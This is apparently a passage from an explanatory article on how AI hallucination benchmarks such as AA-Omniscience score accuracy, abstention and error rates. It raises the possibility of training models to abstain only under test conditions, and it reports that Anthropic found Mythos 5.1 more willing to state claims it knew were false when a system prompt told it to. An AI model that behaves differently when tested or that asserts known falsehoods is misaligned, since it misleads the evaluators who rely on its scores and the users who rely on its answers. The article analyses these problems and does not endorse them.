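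Training a model to abstain under test conditions would be harder to detect. The AA-Omniscience prompt encourages models to decline when unsure, but most users give no such instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro left at least about a fifth of the AA-Omniscience questions unanswered or only partly answered, but it declined only 2% of SimpleQA Verified questions when Epoch AI gave it the question alone. The comparison is rough because the questions differed as well as the instructions, but it suggests that a model may be able to abstain and still rarely do so unless asked. Carbon's error rate of 7% may likewise apply only when the prompt encourages caution. Running the same questions with and without the instruction would test this.

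Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, counts for another 5%. On these two components, Carbon earns about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4. Developers who want to rank highly therefore have a reason to train models to abstain, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for when they argued that the main tests should penalise errors.

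Under this formula, answering one more question correctly can slightly lower a model's result. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong and leaves 10 unanswered or partly answered. If it correctly answered one of those 10, its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22/32 (68.8%) to 22/31 (71.0%), because the rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct. Its result would gain 0.10 points from accuracy and lose about 0.11 from the hallucination rate. Turning a wrong answer into a right one would still raise the result. The net score doesn't have this problem.

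### Beyond the test questions

The questions in AA-Omniscience are very hard, so its error rates are most relevant to a specialist who asks about obscure provisions of tax law or the behaviour of a rarely used software function. These rates are averages over 42 topics, and the rate for the specialist's own topic may be much higher or lower.

The test also largely misses errors about recent events. In the original version, fewer than 2% of the questions with a known date concerned facts that first became available in 2025, so a model can score well while giving outdated answers about who holds an office or which version of a program is current. To go beyond English, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview questions in 12 languages. The questions were based on Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language, so they tested whether the model could state in one language what it had read in another.

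Closed-book tests also can't detect falsehoods that a model states on instruction, and better recall would not prevent them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew were false when instructed to in a system prompt (standing instructions from the business that deploys the model), if it judged the claims to be low in harm.
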